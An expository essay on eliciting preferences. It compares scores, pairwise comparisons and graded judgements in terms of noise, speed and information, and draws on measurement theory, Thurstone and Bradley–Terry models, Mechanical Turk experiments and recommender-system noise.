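# Asking People How Much They Prefer Something: Noise, Speed and Information in Comparisons, Graded Judgements and Scores

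## What can a person be asked about a preference, and what does "strength" mean?

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want, by asking them or by watching what they choose. Market researchers use it to design products, online platforms use it to decide what to recommend, and AI companies use it to collect human judgements for training language models. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a long debate over whether to ask people to rate single items, as IMDb users do when they grade films from 1 to 10, or to judge one item against another. These two methods differ in how much random error the answers contain, how long people take to answer, and what can be computed from the answers.

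### Three flats, five questions

Suppose a renter has visited three flats, one by a canal, one by a park and one by a station, and likes them in that order. A letting agent could ask her for a score, meaning a number for each flat taken alone, and she might give the canal flat 70 out of 100, the park flat 50 and the station flat 20. However, another renter may give 70 to a flat he would barely accept, and the first renter has no obvious way to check that her gap between 20 and 50 is one and a half times as large as her gap between 50 and 70. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a paper on human feedback for language models, observes that people often do not know how to put a number on the quality of an example, even on a scale with only a few steps.

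The agent could instead ask for a comparison, such as whether the canal flat or the park flat is better. The renter can quickly answer "the canal flat", but that doesn't tell the agent how much better it is or whether the renter would want to live in either flat. Xu, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning*, point out that scores of 1 and 2, of 9 and 10, and of 1 and 10 all produce the same comparison. A ranking of all three flats amounts to three comparisons that cannot contradict one another, and it leaves out the same information. The park flat may be nearly as good as the canal flat or nearly as bad as the station flat.

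A graded comparison asks which option a person prefers and by how much. The renter might say that the canal flat is "slightly better", or drag a slider towards it. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from preference strength, collects several designs of this kind. In one, people sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then state how the margins between tiers compare, for instance that the drop from acceptable to dangerous is twice the drop from good to acceptable. The agent learns about the gap from a graded answer, but only on the renter's own scale, since her "slightly" may be another person's "much". She can also give the same answer about two dreadful flats as about two splendid ones.

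Willingness to pay is the largest sum a person would give up to get one option instead of another. It measures strength of preference in a public unit, money, instead of a private one. If the renter would pay an extra £60 a month for the canal flat over the park flat, other people know how much money that is, but not how much it is worth to her. The same sum is presumably worth less to a surgeon than to a student. Xu and colleagues' own proposal is similar. A person sees a $2 bus ride that takes 40 minutes and moves a slider to set the price at which a 10-minute taxi ride seems equally attractive. This gives the researcher a number, although the person only compares one option with another.

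All five questions concern preference strength, which from here on means the size of the difference in value between two options for one person.

### Order, intervals and ratios

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard vocabulary for what such numbers can mean in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of differences also matter, so one may only multiply every number by the same positive constant or add the same constant to every number. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one may only multiply.

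The renter's scores show the difference.

| | Canal | Park | Station | Canal minus park | Park minus station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Doubled, plus 10 | 150 | 110 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Squared | 4,900 | 2,500 | 400 | 2,400 | 2,100 |

All three rows put the flats in the same order. In the first two rows, the lower gap is one and a half times the other gap, but in the third it is the smaller of the two. If every value v becomes av + b, a difference v − w becomes a(v − w), so b drops out and a stretches all differences by the same factor. Squaring stretches high values more than low ones. Somebody who knows only the renter's ranking therefore has no grounds for choosing the first row over the third, and cannot say which gap is larger.

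With only three flats, many other sets of numbers, such as 70, 60 and 20, also keep the lower gap larger. Comparisons of differences determine the numbers up to a positive linear transformation only when the options are numerous and finely spaced. If for any two options there is a third exactly halfway between them in value, a transformation that keeps equal differences equal must send each halfway point to a halfway point, and the only increasing functions that do this are straight lines.

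The distinction matters in practice because averages need interval information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of outcomes, one with ordinal values 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's 3. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, they should not compute means on them. He did not want to ban the practice, because it often led to useful results, but he warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The same worry applies to scores for flats, since putting numbers on a form does not make the scale an interval scale.

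Ratios also require a zero point. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. Similarly, "the canal flat is twice as good as the park flat" has a definite meaning only if something counts as zero, perhaps having no flat at all, although saying that one *gap* is twice another doesn't require a zero.

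### Strength from yes-or-no answers

A researcher may be able to learn about the strength of a preference without asking for numbers. Many economists of the early twentieth century held that choices can reveal only an order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, separate two claims here: that preferences are merely a ranking of options, and that an observer can learn only the ranking from choices. A person could have stronger and weaker preferences even if the second claim were true. And the second claim looks doubtful once the options include gambles, because an ordinal question (one with a "this or that" answer) can then yield more than ordinal information.

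Frank Ramsey had the idea of measuring preferences through choices between gambles in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it famous in the 1940s. Suppose a researcher offers the renter either the park flat for certain or a lottery ticket that brings the canal flat with probability p and the station flat otherwise. She takes the ticket at p = 0.9 and the park flat at p = 0.3. Further questions narrow down the probability at which she has no preference between the two, say 0.6. If she values a ticket at its expected value, the average of the prizes weighted by their probabilities, and the researcher sets the station flat at 0 and the canal flat at 1, the park flat must be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The gap between the station and park flats is then one and a half times the gap between the park and canal flats. The researcher can choose the two endpoints freely, but after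 that the renter's choices determine the park flat's value, without her having to name a number.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, lists the method's conditions. Among other things, the person must be able to rank any two prizes or lotteries, have no circular preferences, and rank two lotteries the same way whatever common prize is mixed into both. There must also be a point of indifference, so the method can't give the park flat a number if the person prefers it to every ticket, however good the odds.

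A deeper objection is that the 0.6 may reflect the renter's attitude to risk as well as the strength of her preferences. A renter who hates uncertainty might hold out for p = 0.8 even if she judges the park flat to be three-fifths of the way from worst to best. The procedure would then give 0.8 and exaggerate the lower gap. *Expected utility* (2002) recalls that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, warned against confusing utility of this kind with the older notion of utility without risk, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called the latter, in its cardinal form, "a meaningless concept". Baccelli and Mongin add that the numbers are unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only for someone who has already decided to represent preferences over lotteries by expected values; the square or the exponential of those expected values would order the lotteries just as well.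 The theorem therefore does not by itself justify reading differences in the numbers as differences in preference.

One can at least put risk on both sides of the question. Suppose a person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

and moving terms across gives u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z): the person prefers w to x by more than y to z. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes built a theory on such pairs in 1956 and left out certain outcomes, because they feared that a taste or distaste for gambling as such would distort the answers. Trying it in the laboratory was harder than they expected. Baccelli and Mongin recount that the participants seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails, so the experimenters had to engrave a die with the meaningless syllables ZEJ and ZOJ to get an event about which nobody had feelings.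 The stakes were a few cents, and the data settled little.

Another approach does not use chance. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, took as their basic judgement that one difference in preference is no greater than another. For the flats, a person would say yes or no to whether the step from station to park is larger than the step from park to canal. Suppes and Winet suggested several ways to infer such judgements from behaviour. A person could pay to swap one item for a better one, and the larger payment would mark the larger difference. This requires only that payments rise with differences in preference, not that they be proportional to them. Alternatively, a housewife who had been given a toaster and a waxer could choose between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender.

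Suppes and Winet proved that if such judgements meet eleven conditions, the options can be given numbers whose differences match the judgements, and that these numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Their theorem covers the sizes of differences but not their direction, which comes from ordinary comparisons. One condition requires a midpoint between any two options. They conceded that six household appliances are too few to satisfy it, though more items would come closer. The trading version has another weakness. Someone who chooses to trade the toaster for the waffle iron prefers the pair "waffle iron and waxer" to the pair "toaster and blender", and that reveals differences in value only if the items neither complement nor replace each other. Ten years later, Suppes still knew of no experiment that had tried the versions with money or work. Suppes and Winet saw little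 reason to be ashamed of simply asking people to introspect. *ResponseRank* describes a later method called DistQ that comes close to this by showing someone two comparisons and asking which is easier to tell apart.

Even when these methods work well, they measure only differences within one person, so they can't show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two imaginary people who give identical answers about every lottery, although the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

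### Three kinds of error

So far the renter has answered without error. Real answers contain at least three kinds, and they call for different remedies. A simple equation keeps them apart:

score = value + personal shift + shared bias + noise.

Noise is the random part of a single answer. The renter gives the canal flat 66 on Monday and 75 on Thursday, though nothing about the flat has changed. Averaging reduces noise at a known rate. If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation (typical size) of 20 points, the noise in the average of 100 independent answers has a standard deviation of 2.

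Miscalibration is a stable difference in how people use the scale, so that one person's 7 is another's 5. Suppose two renters agree that the canal flat is worth 70 and the park flat 50, but the first adds 15 points to every score and the second subtracts 15. If the first scores only the park flat and the second only the canal flat, the park flat wins by 65 to 55. If both score both flats, the shifts cancel and the averages are correct. Some people also stretch or squeeze the scale, for example by only giving scores from 40 to 60, which distorts the differences between their scores as well. Neither habit affects a comparison, because neither changes which flat is better. Shifting doesn't affect a graded comparison either, but stretching or squeezing does. Xu and colleagues note that a single person's scale can also drift over time, so even one renter's scores may not be comparable if given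 weeks apart.

Asking more people does not correct a bias they all share. If the agent photographed the canal flat on the only sunny day of the month, all renters may overrate it, and asking a thousand more would only make the wrong answer look more certain. This bias affects comparisons too. The answer scale can also cause an error that everyone shares. Fageot and colleagues mention that the best items crowd together at the maximum score, where a system can no longer tell them apart.

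### Latent values and two formulas

To combine noisy answers, statisticians posit a latent value for each option, an unobserved number that the answers reflect with error. The same latent values can lie behind several question formats. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write them side by side, with v for latent value and ε for noise:

- score: y = v₁ + ε
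- scored difference, a form of graded comparison: y = v₁ − v₂ + ε
- comparison: y = the sign of (v₁ − v₂ + ε)

The three formats can differ in how noisy they are, and there is evidence that comparisons are often less noisy. Comparisons depend only on differences between latent values, so adding 1,000 to every value would not change the answers. Fageot and colleagues connect the formats differently, by treating a score as a comparison with an imaginary item whose value the model learns from the data. That value marks the boundary between favourable and unfavourable, which comparisons between real items cannot locate.

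The third line, with normally distributed noise, is the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In the version that *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives, each option has its own noise level σ, and the probability that a person chooses option 1 is

P = Φ( (v₁ − v₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Take the canal flat at 70, the park flat at 50 and a noise level of 20 for each. The difference is 20, the combined noise is √800 ≈ 28.3, and Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76. The renter picks the canal flat about three times in four.

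The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. With a scale parameter s for the noise,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v₁ − v₂)/s)).

Setting s to 15.6 gives the noise the same overall spread as in the Thurstone example, and the probability is 0.78. An equivalent way to write the model gives each option a positive "worth". An option's chance of winning is then its worth divided by the two options' combined worth. Here the canal flat has 3.6 times the worth of the park flat, so its chance is 3.6/4.6, which is again 0.78.

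Both curves rest on an assumption about the shape of the noise, not on anything known about renters. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply, so if the canal flat beats the park flat at 3 to 1 and the park flat beats the station flat at 2 to 1, the canal flat must beat the station flat at 6 to 1. Thurstone's model, with equal noise for all the flats, makes it about 6.4 to 1. A gap that small would be hard to detect, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) also describes their estimates as nearly identical, and gives easier computation as one reason to choose Bradley–Terry. However, *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) finds that the choice of noise can make a significant difference to the estimates, at least in the wider family of models to which both belong.

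This can happen when comparisons are lopsided. If one flat wins 999 times in 1,000, the gap in value is about 87 points under the Thurstone model with the noise levels above, and about 108 under the Bradley–Terry model. Both models rank the flats in the same order, but the second estimate of strength is about a quarter larger, and the only evidence for choosing between the models is the one answer in 1,000 that went the other way.

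## Are comparisons less noisy and faster than scores?

Researchers who collect human judgements often assume that people give comparisons more easily and reliably than scores. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, for instance, makes this assumption in proposing that students on large online courses say which of two projects is better instead of marking each one. The assumption is not obvious. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it conveys at most one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can take about a hundred values. There is even an argument that asking for comparisons can never be better than asking for scores.

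### Why a score seems to contain the comparison

If the renter scores the canal flat 70 and the park flat 50, the letting agent can work out which one the renter prefers, but can't work out the scores from the preference alone. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about their source. Turning scores into comparisons is a form of processing, so it seems that the best estimate from comparisons should never beat the best estimate from scores.

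Shah and colleagues point out that this assumes the same random error in both kinds of answer. If the renter's scores are as noisy as in the Thurstone example, with a standard deviation of 20 points each, the park flat will wrongly score higher 24% of the time. If she looks at photographs of the two flats side by side, her impression of the difference might have a standard deviation of only 15, and she would name the wrong flat 9% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of direct judgement, because it applies only to comparisons computed from scores.

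If people compare two things by silently scoring both and subtracting, as the argument assumes, direct comparisons should contain about as many mistakes as comparisons computed from scores. Fewer mistakes in the direct comparisons would mean that people compare in some other way, and the argument would fail. Asking for scores could still be better overall, because scores also indicate how large a difference is.

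When comparisons are derived from scores, the theorem applies and the loss is easy to see. In *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs*, Shah, Bradley and colleagues (2013) took 7,242 marks that students on an online course had given each other's homework and converted them into 16,310 comparisons. They then held back some of the marks and predicted which of two pieces of homework a grader had marked higher. Predictions from the median of each student's marks were wrong 24.1% of the time, compared with 27.2% for a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the comparisons. A model that also estimated each student's grading ability reduced the error to 24.2%. Anyone who already has scores therefore has good reason to keep them rather than convert them to comparisons.

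### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

To find out what happens when people compare directly, Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each experiment and randomly gave each worker either a scoring or a comparison version. Workers earned 20 cents, could take part in a given experiment only once, and needed at least 100 approved jobs and a 95% approval rate.

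An earlier preprint by Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, describes the seven tasks. Workers in the scoring groups estimated what percentage of a box each of 25 circles filled, the ages of 10 people in photographs, the distances between 16 pairs of American cities, the number of misspelled words in each of 8 paragraphs and the pitch of 10 piano notes. They also rated 10 advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and 20 images for relevance to the search query "Internet". Workers in the comparison groups saw the same material in pairs and chose the bigger circle, the older person and so on.

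The researchers then turned each worker's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Both answers came from the same person, so stable miscalibration can't explain extra mistakes in the converted scores, but noise, ties or a scale that drifts as the worker goes along can.

The table shows the share of wrong answers reported in the 2015 paper, alongside the preprint's figures. Taglines and image relevance have no correct answers, so their figures are the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

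| Task | Comparisons, 2015 | Scores, 2015 | Comparisons, 2014 | Scores, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 6% | 18% |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 40% | 46% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 20% | 31% |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 29% | 31% |
| Image relevance | 31% | 35% | 22% | 27% |

In the 2015 figures, direct comparisons have the lower error in six of the seven tasks. The difference is large for circles and piano notes and small for the other tasks. If each group had about fifty workers, and the number of comparisons was between half the number of items and the full number, the 9-point gap for piano notes is roughly two and a half to three and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The gap for circles is about ten times its standard error, and the gaps for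 ages, city distances and spelling are less than twice theirs. These ratios may be too high, because answers from the same worker tend to resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of independent answers.

So the experiment refutes the claim that a comparison is just two scores and a subtraction, since one clear counterexample is enough. It gives much weaker support to the broader claim that comparisons are less noisy whatever the task.

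### What changed after the preprint

The preprint made the case for comparisons look stronger, with comparisons ahead in all seven tasks. Its most striking result was for city distances, where scores put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the 2015 version, that figure is 20%, and the scores' error rates are also 1 to 4 percentage points lower for circles, piano notes and spelling. The error rates of direct comparisons are the same in both versions for all five tasks with a correct answer. For taglines and image relevance, all the figures are higher in the 2015 version, and comparisons go from slightly better than scores to slightly worse for taglines. Shah et al.'s 2016 journal version has the same table as the 2015 paper, so the revision took place between 2014 and 2015.

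The method doesn't explain the change, because both versions describe the conversion of scores in nearly the same words. New data seem unlikely too, since the estimates that combine several workers' answers are identical in both. One of those estimates fits the old figure better. Combining the distances given by five workers at a time produced an order with an average rank correlation of 0.085 with the true order, which corresponds to about 46% of pairs the wrong way round. Five workers together would normally do better than one. A few very wrong mileages could distort an average without much affecting most workers' own orderings, so the 20% may still be right, but the city task is a poor basis for strong conclusions.

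Two of the times also changed. The preprint gives 144 seconds for comparing paragraphs and 305 seconds for estimating city distances, while the 2015 version gives 316 and 144 seconds respectively. The 144 appears under a different task in each version, which looks like a mistake in one of the tables, presumably the earlier one.

### Ties and badly chosen scales

A worker who gives two circles the same score hasn't said which is bigger. Shah and colleagues count a tie as half an error. That seems fair, since a worker in the comparison group who sees no difference has to guess and will be wrong half the time on average. But two circles may also tie because the scale is too coarse to record a difference the worker saw.

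The circle task was prone to this. In an earlier run with 50 workers, which Shah and colleagues reported in 2013, direct comparisons were wrong 6.5% of the time, while scores put 13.5% of pairs in the wrong order and tied another 15.7%. The circles had an average radius of 25 pixels in a box 200 pixels wide, so most of them filled between 4 and 6% of the box and none filled much more than 7%. A worker with perfect eyesight who answered in whole percentages would have had only a handful of numbers for 25 circles. The unsuitable scale therefore explains part of the wide gap for circles. Ties don't explain all of it, because scores would have had about twice as many errors as comparisons even if every tie had counted as correct. The age task had no ties, and its error rates were 12.9% for comparisons and 17.5% for scores.

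Coarse scales cause the same problem outside perception tasks. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people judge texts of known quality levels, such as "excellent" and "good", either by choosing between two texts or by awarding points on a rubric of separate criteria. On single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Where the points differed, the better text usually had more of them. Adding up points over many criteria can break some of these ties, but the scores on a single criterion often don't show which text is better. The original argument then fails even if people do compare by scoring silently, because the scale discards the difference before anyone writes down an answer.

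### Noise or taste?

Five of the seven tasks on Mechanical Turk are not about preferences. A worker can be wrong about the age of the man in the photograph, but no outside fact makes the renter wrong to prefer the canal flat. People might well be better at comparing ages than at estimating them, but no better at comparing flats than at scoring them.

Taglines and image relevance come closer to preferences, but workers judging them may disagree either because they make mistakes or because their preferences differ. In direct comparisons of taglines, two workers disagree 44% of the time, and either cause could produce that figure. Suppose all workers prefer the same tagline and each answer is wrong with probability e. Two workers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e), or 44% when e = 1/3. If instead nobody makes mistakes but a third of the workers prefer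 the other tagline, the probability that two workers disagree is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, which is also 44%.

A better format could even increase disagreement by recording real differences in taste that a worse one misses. Scores' 2-point lead for taglines is therefore no evidence that comparisons are noisier, and comparisons' 4-point lead for images is not much evidence that they are less noisy.

Asking the same person the same question twice gets around this problem, because other people's tastes no longer matter. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did this with 15 art experts who compared pairs of paintings. When a pair came up again, experts gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the expert. If an expert's opinion stays the same and she errs independently with probability e on each comparison, her two answers agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). That puts e between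 3% and 12%. Experts who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they are, so the true error rates may be higher. These figures cover only comparisons, so finding out which format is noisier would also require repeated scores from the same experts.

People can also judge the resulting rankings themselves. In a crowdsourcing experiment, 600 workers judged ten popular paintings in three ways: by giving them up to five stars, by comparing pairs, and by magnitude estimation, a kind of scoring in which people express strength with numbers of their own choosing. Each worker then saw the three rankings from their own answers, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that best matched their taste. Workers tended to favour the method they had used last, but the ranking from comparisons got the most votes whatever order the methods came in.

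This is the most direct evidence here about preferences, since each worker is the authority on her own taste. But the comparison ranking was based on more answers than the other two. The experiment produced 39,000 answers, or 65 per worker, which matches ten star ratings, ten magnitude estimates and all 45 possible pairs of ten paintings. The comparison ranking therefore used four and a half times as many answers as either of the others. The star ranking also had to contain ties, because there were only five possible ratings for ten paintings. The result shows that a full set of comparisons can produce a ranking people recognise as their own, but a single comparison may be no more reliable than a single score.

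Agreement between people is easier to measure, and many studies rely on it. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) had eight participants judge how well captions described images, and found higher agreement for comparisons than for scores from 1 to 5. Some of that advantage may come from miscalibration, which makes people's scores differ but doesn't affect their comparisons. This is a benefit of comparisons when pooling answers from many people, but it isn't evidence that each answer is less noisy.

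High agreement can also reflect a bias that everyone shares. *JudgmentBench* notes that people can favour the longer of two texts. To separate length from quality, the researchers regenerated the weaker text in 300 pairs to reverse which text was longer, and had returning participants judge the new pairs. Repeating the original question wouldn't reveal such a bias, because people who favour longer texts will probably do so again.

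### Time per task and time per answer

Workers on Mechanical Turk finished the comparison version sooner in all seven experiments. The table gives the median times from the 2015 paper. Its last column shows how long a comparison took relative to a score, assuming that each item appeared in only one pair and there were therefore half as many comparisons as scores. The column has no entry for circles, for which the 2013 paper gives the number of questions.

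| Task | Comparison version | Scoring version | Ratio per task | Ratio per answer if each item appeared once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 98 s | 181 s | 54% | – |
| Ages | 31 s | 70 s | 44% | 89% |
| City distances | 84 s | 144 s | 58% | 117% |
| Spelling mistakes | 316 s | 525 s | 60% | 120% |
| Piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 49% | 99% |
| Taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 73% | 147% |
| Image relevance | 105 s | 185 s | 57% | 114% |

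Comparison tasks took 44 to 73% as long as scoring tasks. These times are for whole tasks, and the two versions may have had different numbers of questions, so they don't show that a single comparison takes about half as long as a single score. Ten photographs make ten scoring questions, but they could make five pairs, nine pairs or as many as 45. A comparison of two ages would have taken 6.2 seconds if there were five pairs and 3.1 seconds if there were ten, compared with 7 seconds for a single estimate.

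The 2013 run of the circle task had 25 questions in both versions. If the later run kept that design, a comparison took 3.9 seconds and a score took 7.2 seconds, even though the comparison required looking at two circles instead of one.

For three of the other tasks, we can infer the minimum number of comparisons. Shah and colleagues estimated values for spelling, city distances and piano notes from the comparisons, which requires pairs that link all the items into a single network. If every worker answered the same pairs, linking ten notes takes at least nine comparisons, so a comparison of two notes took at most 7.3 seconds, against 13.4 for a score. The same reasoning gives at most 5.6 seconds against 9 for city distances, and at most 45 against 66 for spelling. So comparisons were probably quicker per answer in four of the seven tasks, by roughly a third to a half. The question remains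 open for ages, taglines and image relevance. Shah and colleagues couldn't estimate ages from the comparisons because the pairs did not link all ten photographs, as would happen with five separate pairs. Taglines and image relevance are the tasks most like preferences.

Comparisons may be faster partly because choosing one of two options takes less work than deciding on a number and typing it. People who score also have to work out what the numbers mean. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports that participants often reread a caption to decide where it belonged on the scale from 1 to 5, but could compare captions immediately. Yet the study found no significant difference in time. A rating took about 10 seconds on average, much of it spent reading, which limits how much time a faster decision can save. The paper calls comparisons time-efficient, but its timings don't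 support that. With only eight participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Comparisons did save time in *Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025), where software developers estimated how much work planned features would take. Developers usually express this in "story points", a unit of effort with no fixed meaning in hours. Participants took less time to judge which of two features needed more work than to assign points to one, even though they had to read two descriptions. Scoring may be slowest on scales like this, whose units have no fixed meaning. Participants were also more confident in their comparisons, but this doesn't show that the comparisons were more accurate. Because people can be wrong about effort, the result applies to preferences only by analogy.

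In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some art experts were faster at comparing two paintings than at scoring one, and others were slower. Their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for a score and from 21 to 28 seconds for a comparison. The software may have slowed the comparisons, because it made experts look at a pair for at least 10 seconds but at a single painting for at least 5. However, the experts scored the paintings first and compared them after a rest, so they already knew the pictures, which may have sped up the comparisons. The experts' times varied much less for comparisons than for scores. The slowest took a third longer than the fastest to compare a pair, whereas for scores the slowest took almost four times as long, perhaps because some experts consulted the scoring guidelines far more than others.

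### Time for a whole set of items

The same experts spent about 7 hours on scoring and 108 hours on comparing, almost entirely because comparing involved more questions. At 21 to 28 seconds per pair, 108 hours shared among 15 people is roughly 900 to 1,200 comparisons each. A set of N items requires N scores but contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 paintings need 50 scores but contain 1,225 pairs. The crowd workers had the same problem on a smaller scale, taking clearly longer to compare their ten paintings than to score them in either way.

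Researchers don't have to ask about every pair. If someone prefers the canal flat to the park flat and the park flat to the station flat, comparing the canal flat with the station flat adds little. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, picked pairs at random and combined the answers with the Elo system from chess, which raises the winner's rating after each comparison and lowers the loser's. In simulations and on real data, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 100 items to 1,000 then requires 15 times as many comparisons. Scoring requires 10 times as many scores, so comparisons still fall behind as the set grows, but far more slowly than if every pair were compared, which would require about 100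 times as many.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also found that, under most of the conditions they tried, comparisons labelled subjective qualities such as the toxicity of online comments more accurately than the usual method of asking several people for a yes or no and taking the majority answer. This doesn't show that comparisons are more accurate than scores, because a yes-or-no label is much coarser than a score. The finding also rests mainly on simulated labellers whose errors follow the researchers' own model, so it can show what would happen if people behaved that way, but it doesn't measure how noisy real people are.

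For large sets, some researchers prefer to improve the scores instead. *Baby Bear* (2024) tests several ways to place items such as texts on a continuous scale, for example from negative to positive sentiment. In each method, the number of answers grows only in proportion to the number of items, and a simple slider was the most reliable and efficient. All the methods tested were forms of scoring, so a slider may still be noisier than a comparison. But someone with 1,000 texts to label can collect several slider scores for each text in the time that a full set of comparisons would take, and averaging those scores reduces their noise.

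## Why do scores vary, and can the variation be corrected?

Averaging several scores reduces only the random part of the variation. Some of the variation has a pattern, because a score can depend on which item came before it, how long the person has been scoring, and who the person is. Averaging may not remove these patterns, however many scores are included, but someone who understands a pattern may be able to correct for it.

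### The influence of the previous item

Psychologists have studied the effect of order mostly with simple sounds and shapes. In an absolute identification task, a person hears tones that differ only in pitch or loudness and names each one by its place in the set, such as "4". The experimenter then usually gives the correct number. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, review decades of these experiments, in which people can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the set, but mix up the same tones when the set is larger. In one experiment, spacing the tones out by widening their range from 420–563 hertz to 363–652 hertz made almost no difference, which suggests that people don't mix them up simply because they sound too similar.

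The mistakes also depend on the order of the tones. Answers lean towards the previous tone, so they are too low after a lower tone and too high after a higher one. Tones before that push answers slightly the other way. Stewart and colleagues explain this with a relative judgement model. In their model, people judge how far each tone is from the previous one and combine that difference with the correct answer for the previous tone, rather than looking up each tone on a scale in their memory.

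This explanation is disputed. Other researchers found that people are more accurate after large jumps between tones, and the model seemed unable to predict this while still predicting the other results it had got right. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the improvement if its parameters are estimated from individual trials, though the predicted improvement is too small. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against the model. The dispute is only about what causes the order effects, and Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong ones.

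A flat has no correct score, so a letting agent can't tell the renter whether hers was right. But answers also lean towards the previous item in magnitude estimation, so the renter's score for the park flat may well depend on which flat she saw before it. We can't work out the size of this effect from the experiments with tones. If the agent shows everyone the flats in the same order, all scores for the park flat shift in a similar way, and asking more renters doesn't remove the shift. Shuffling the order for each renter turns the shift into noise, which averages out over many renters.

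Relative judgement could also make a person's scale drift. Suppose the renter scores each flat by adding a judged difference to her previous score, and each judgement has a random error of 5 points. Her errors add up because she isn't told the correct score after each flat, as people in the laboratory are after each tone. After 16 more flats, her scores are typically off by 5 × √16 = 20 points. This is an extreme case, since she presumably also remembers roughly what she gave the earlier flats.

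People also speed up during a session. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) analysed the ratings that 348 people gave to films and product reviews over four pages of items. The average time per item fell from 12.5 seconds on the first page to 8.4 seconds on the last. The first and last scores may not reflect the same amount of thought, though faster answers aren't necessarily worse.

Raters also supposedly avoid the ends of the scale. Participants in Stewart and colleagues' own experiment did this, but Sparling and Sen describe the opposite on YouTube, which dropped its five-star scale because two, three and four stars together made up only 5% of ratings. Laboratory participants have to answer every time, while people who choose to rate a video probably tend to love or hate it. Stretching everyone's scores away from the middle would therefore help in the laboratory but do harm on YouTube.

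### Asking the same person again

Repeated ratings show how much a person's score for the same item can vary. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked 67 people to rate five film and television trailers five times each on a five-star scale, with other trailers in between to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. In 213 of the 335 combinations of a person and a trailer, the person gave at least two different ratings. Even for the trailer with the most consistent ratings, only about half the participants gave the same rating every time.

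This noise limits how accurately a recommender system can predict ratings. If a person's ratings of a film vary around an average of μ with a standard deviation of σ, and the system predicts π, then

expected squared error = σ² + (μ − π)².

A perfect system would predict μ, which would remove the second term but not the first. The remaining error is called the "magic barrier", which *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes as the lowest error we can expect from any recommendation algorithm.

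Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier at about 0.73 stars for their trailers. This figure is too high because it leaves out the 122 combinations in which the rating never changed, but their formula also underestimates the variance by a fifth on average with only five ratings. Correcting both problems gives about 0.65 stars. Two ratings of the same trailer by the same person would then typically differ by 0.65 × √2, or about 0.9 stars, because both contain noise.

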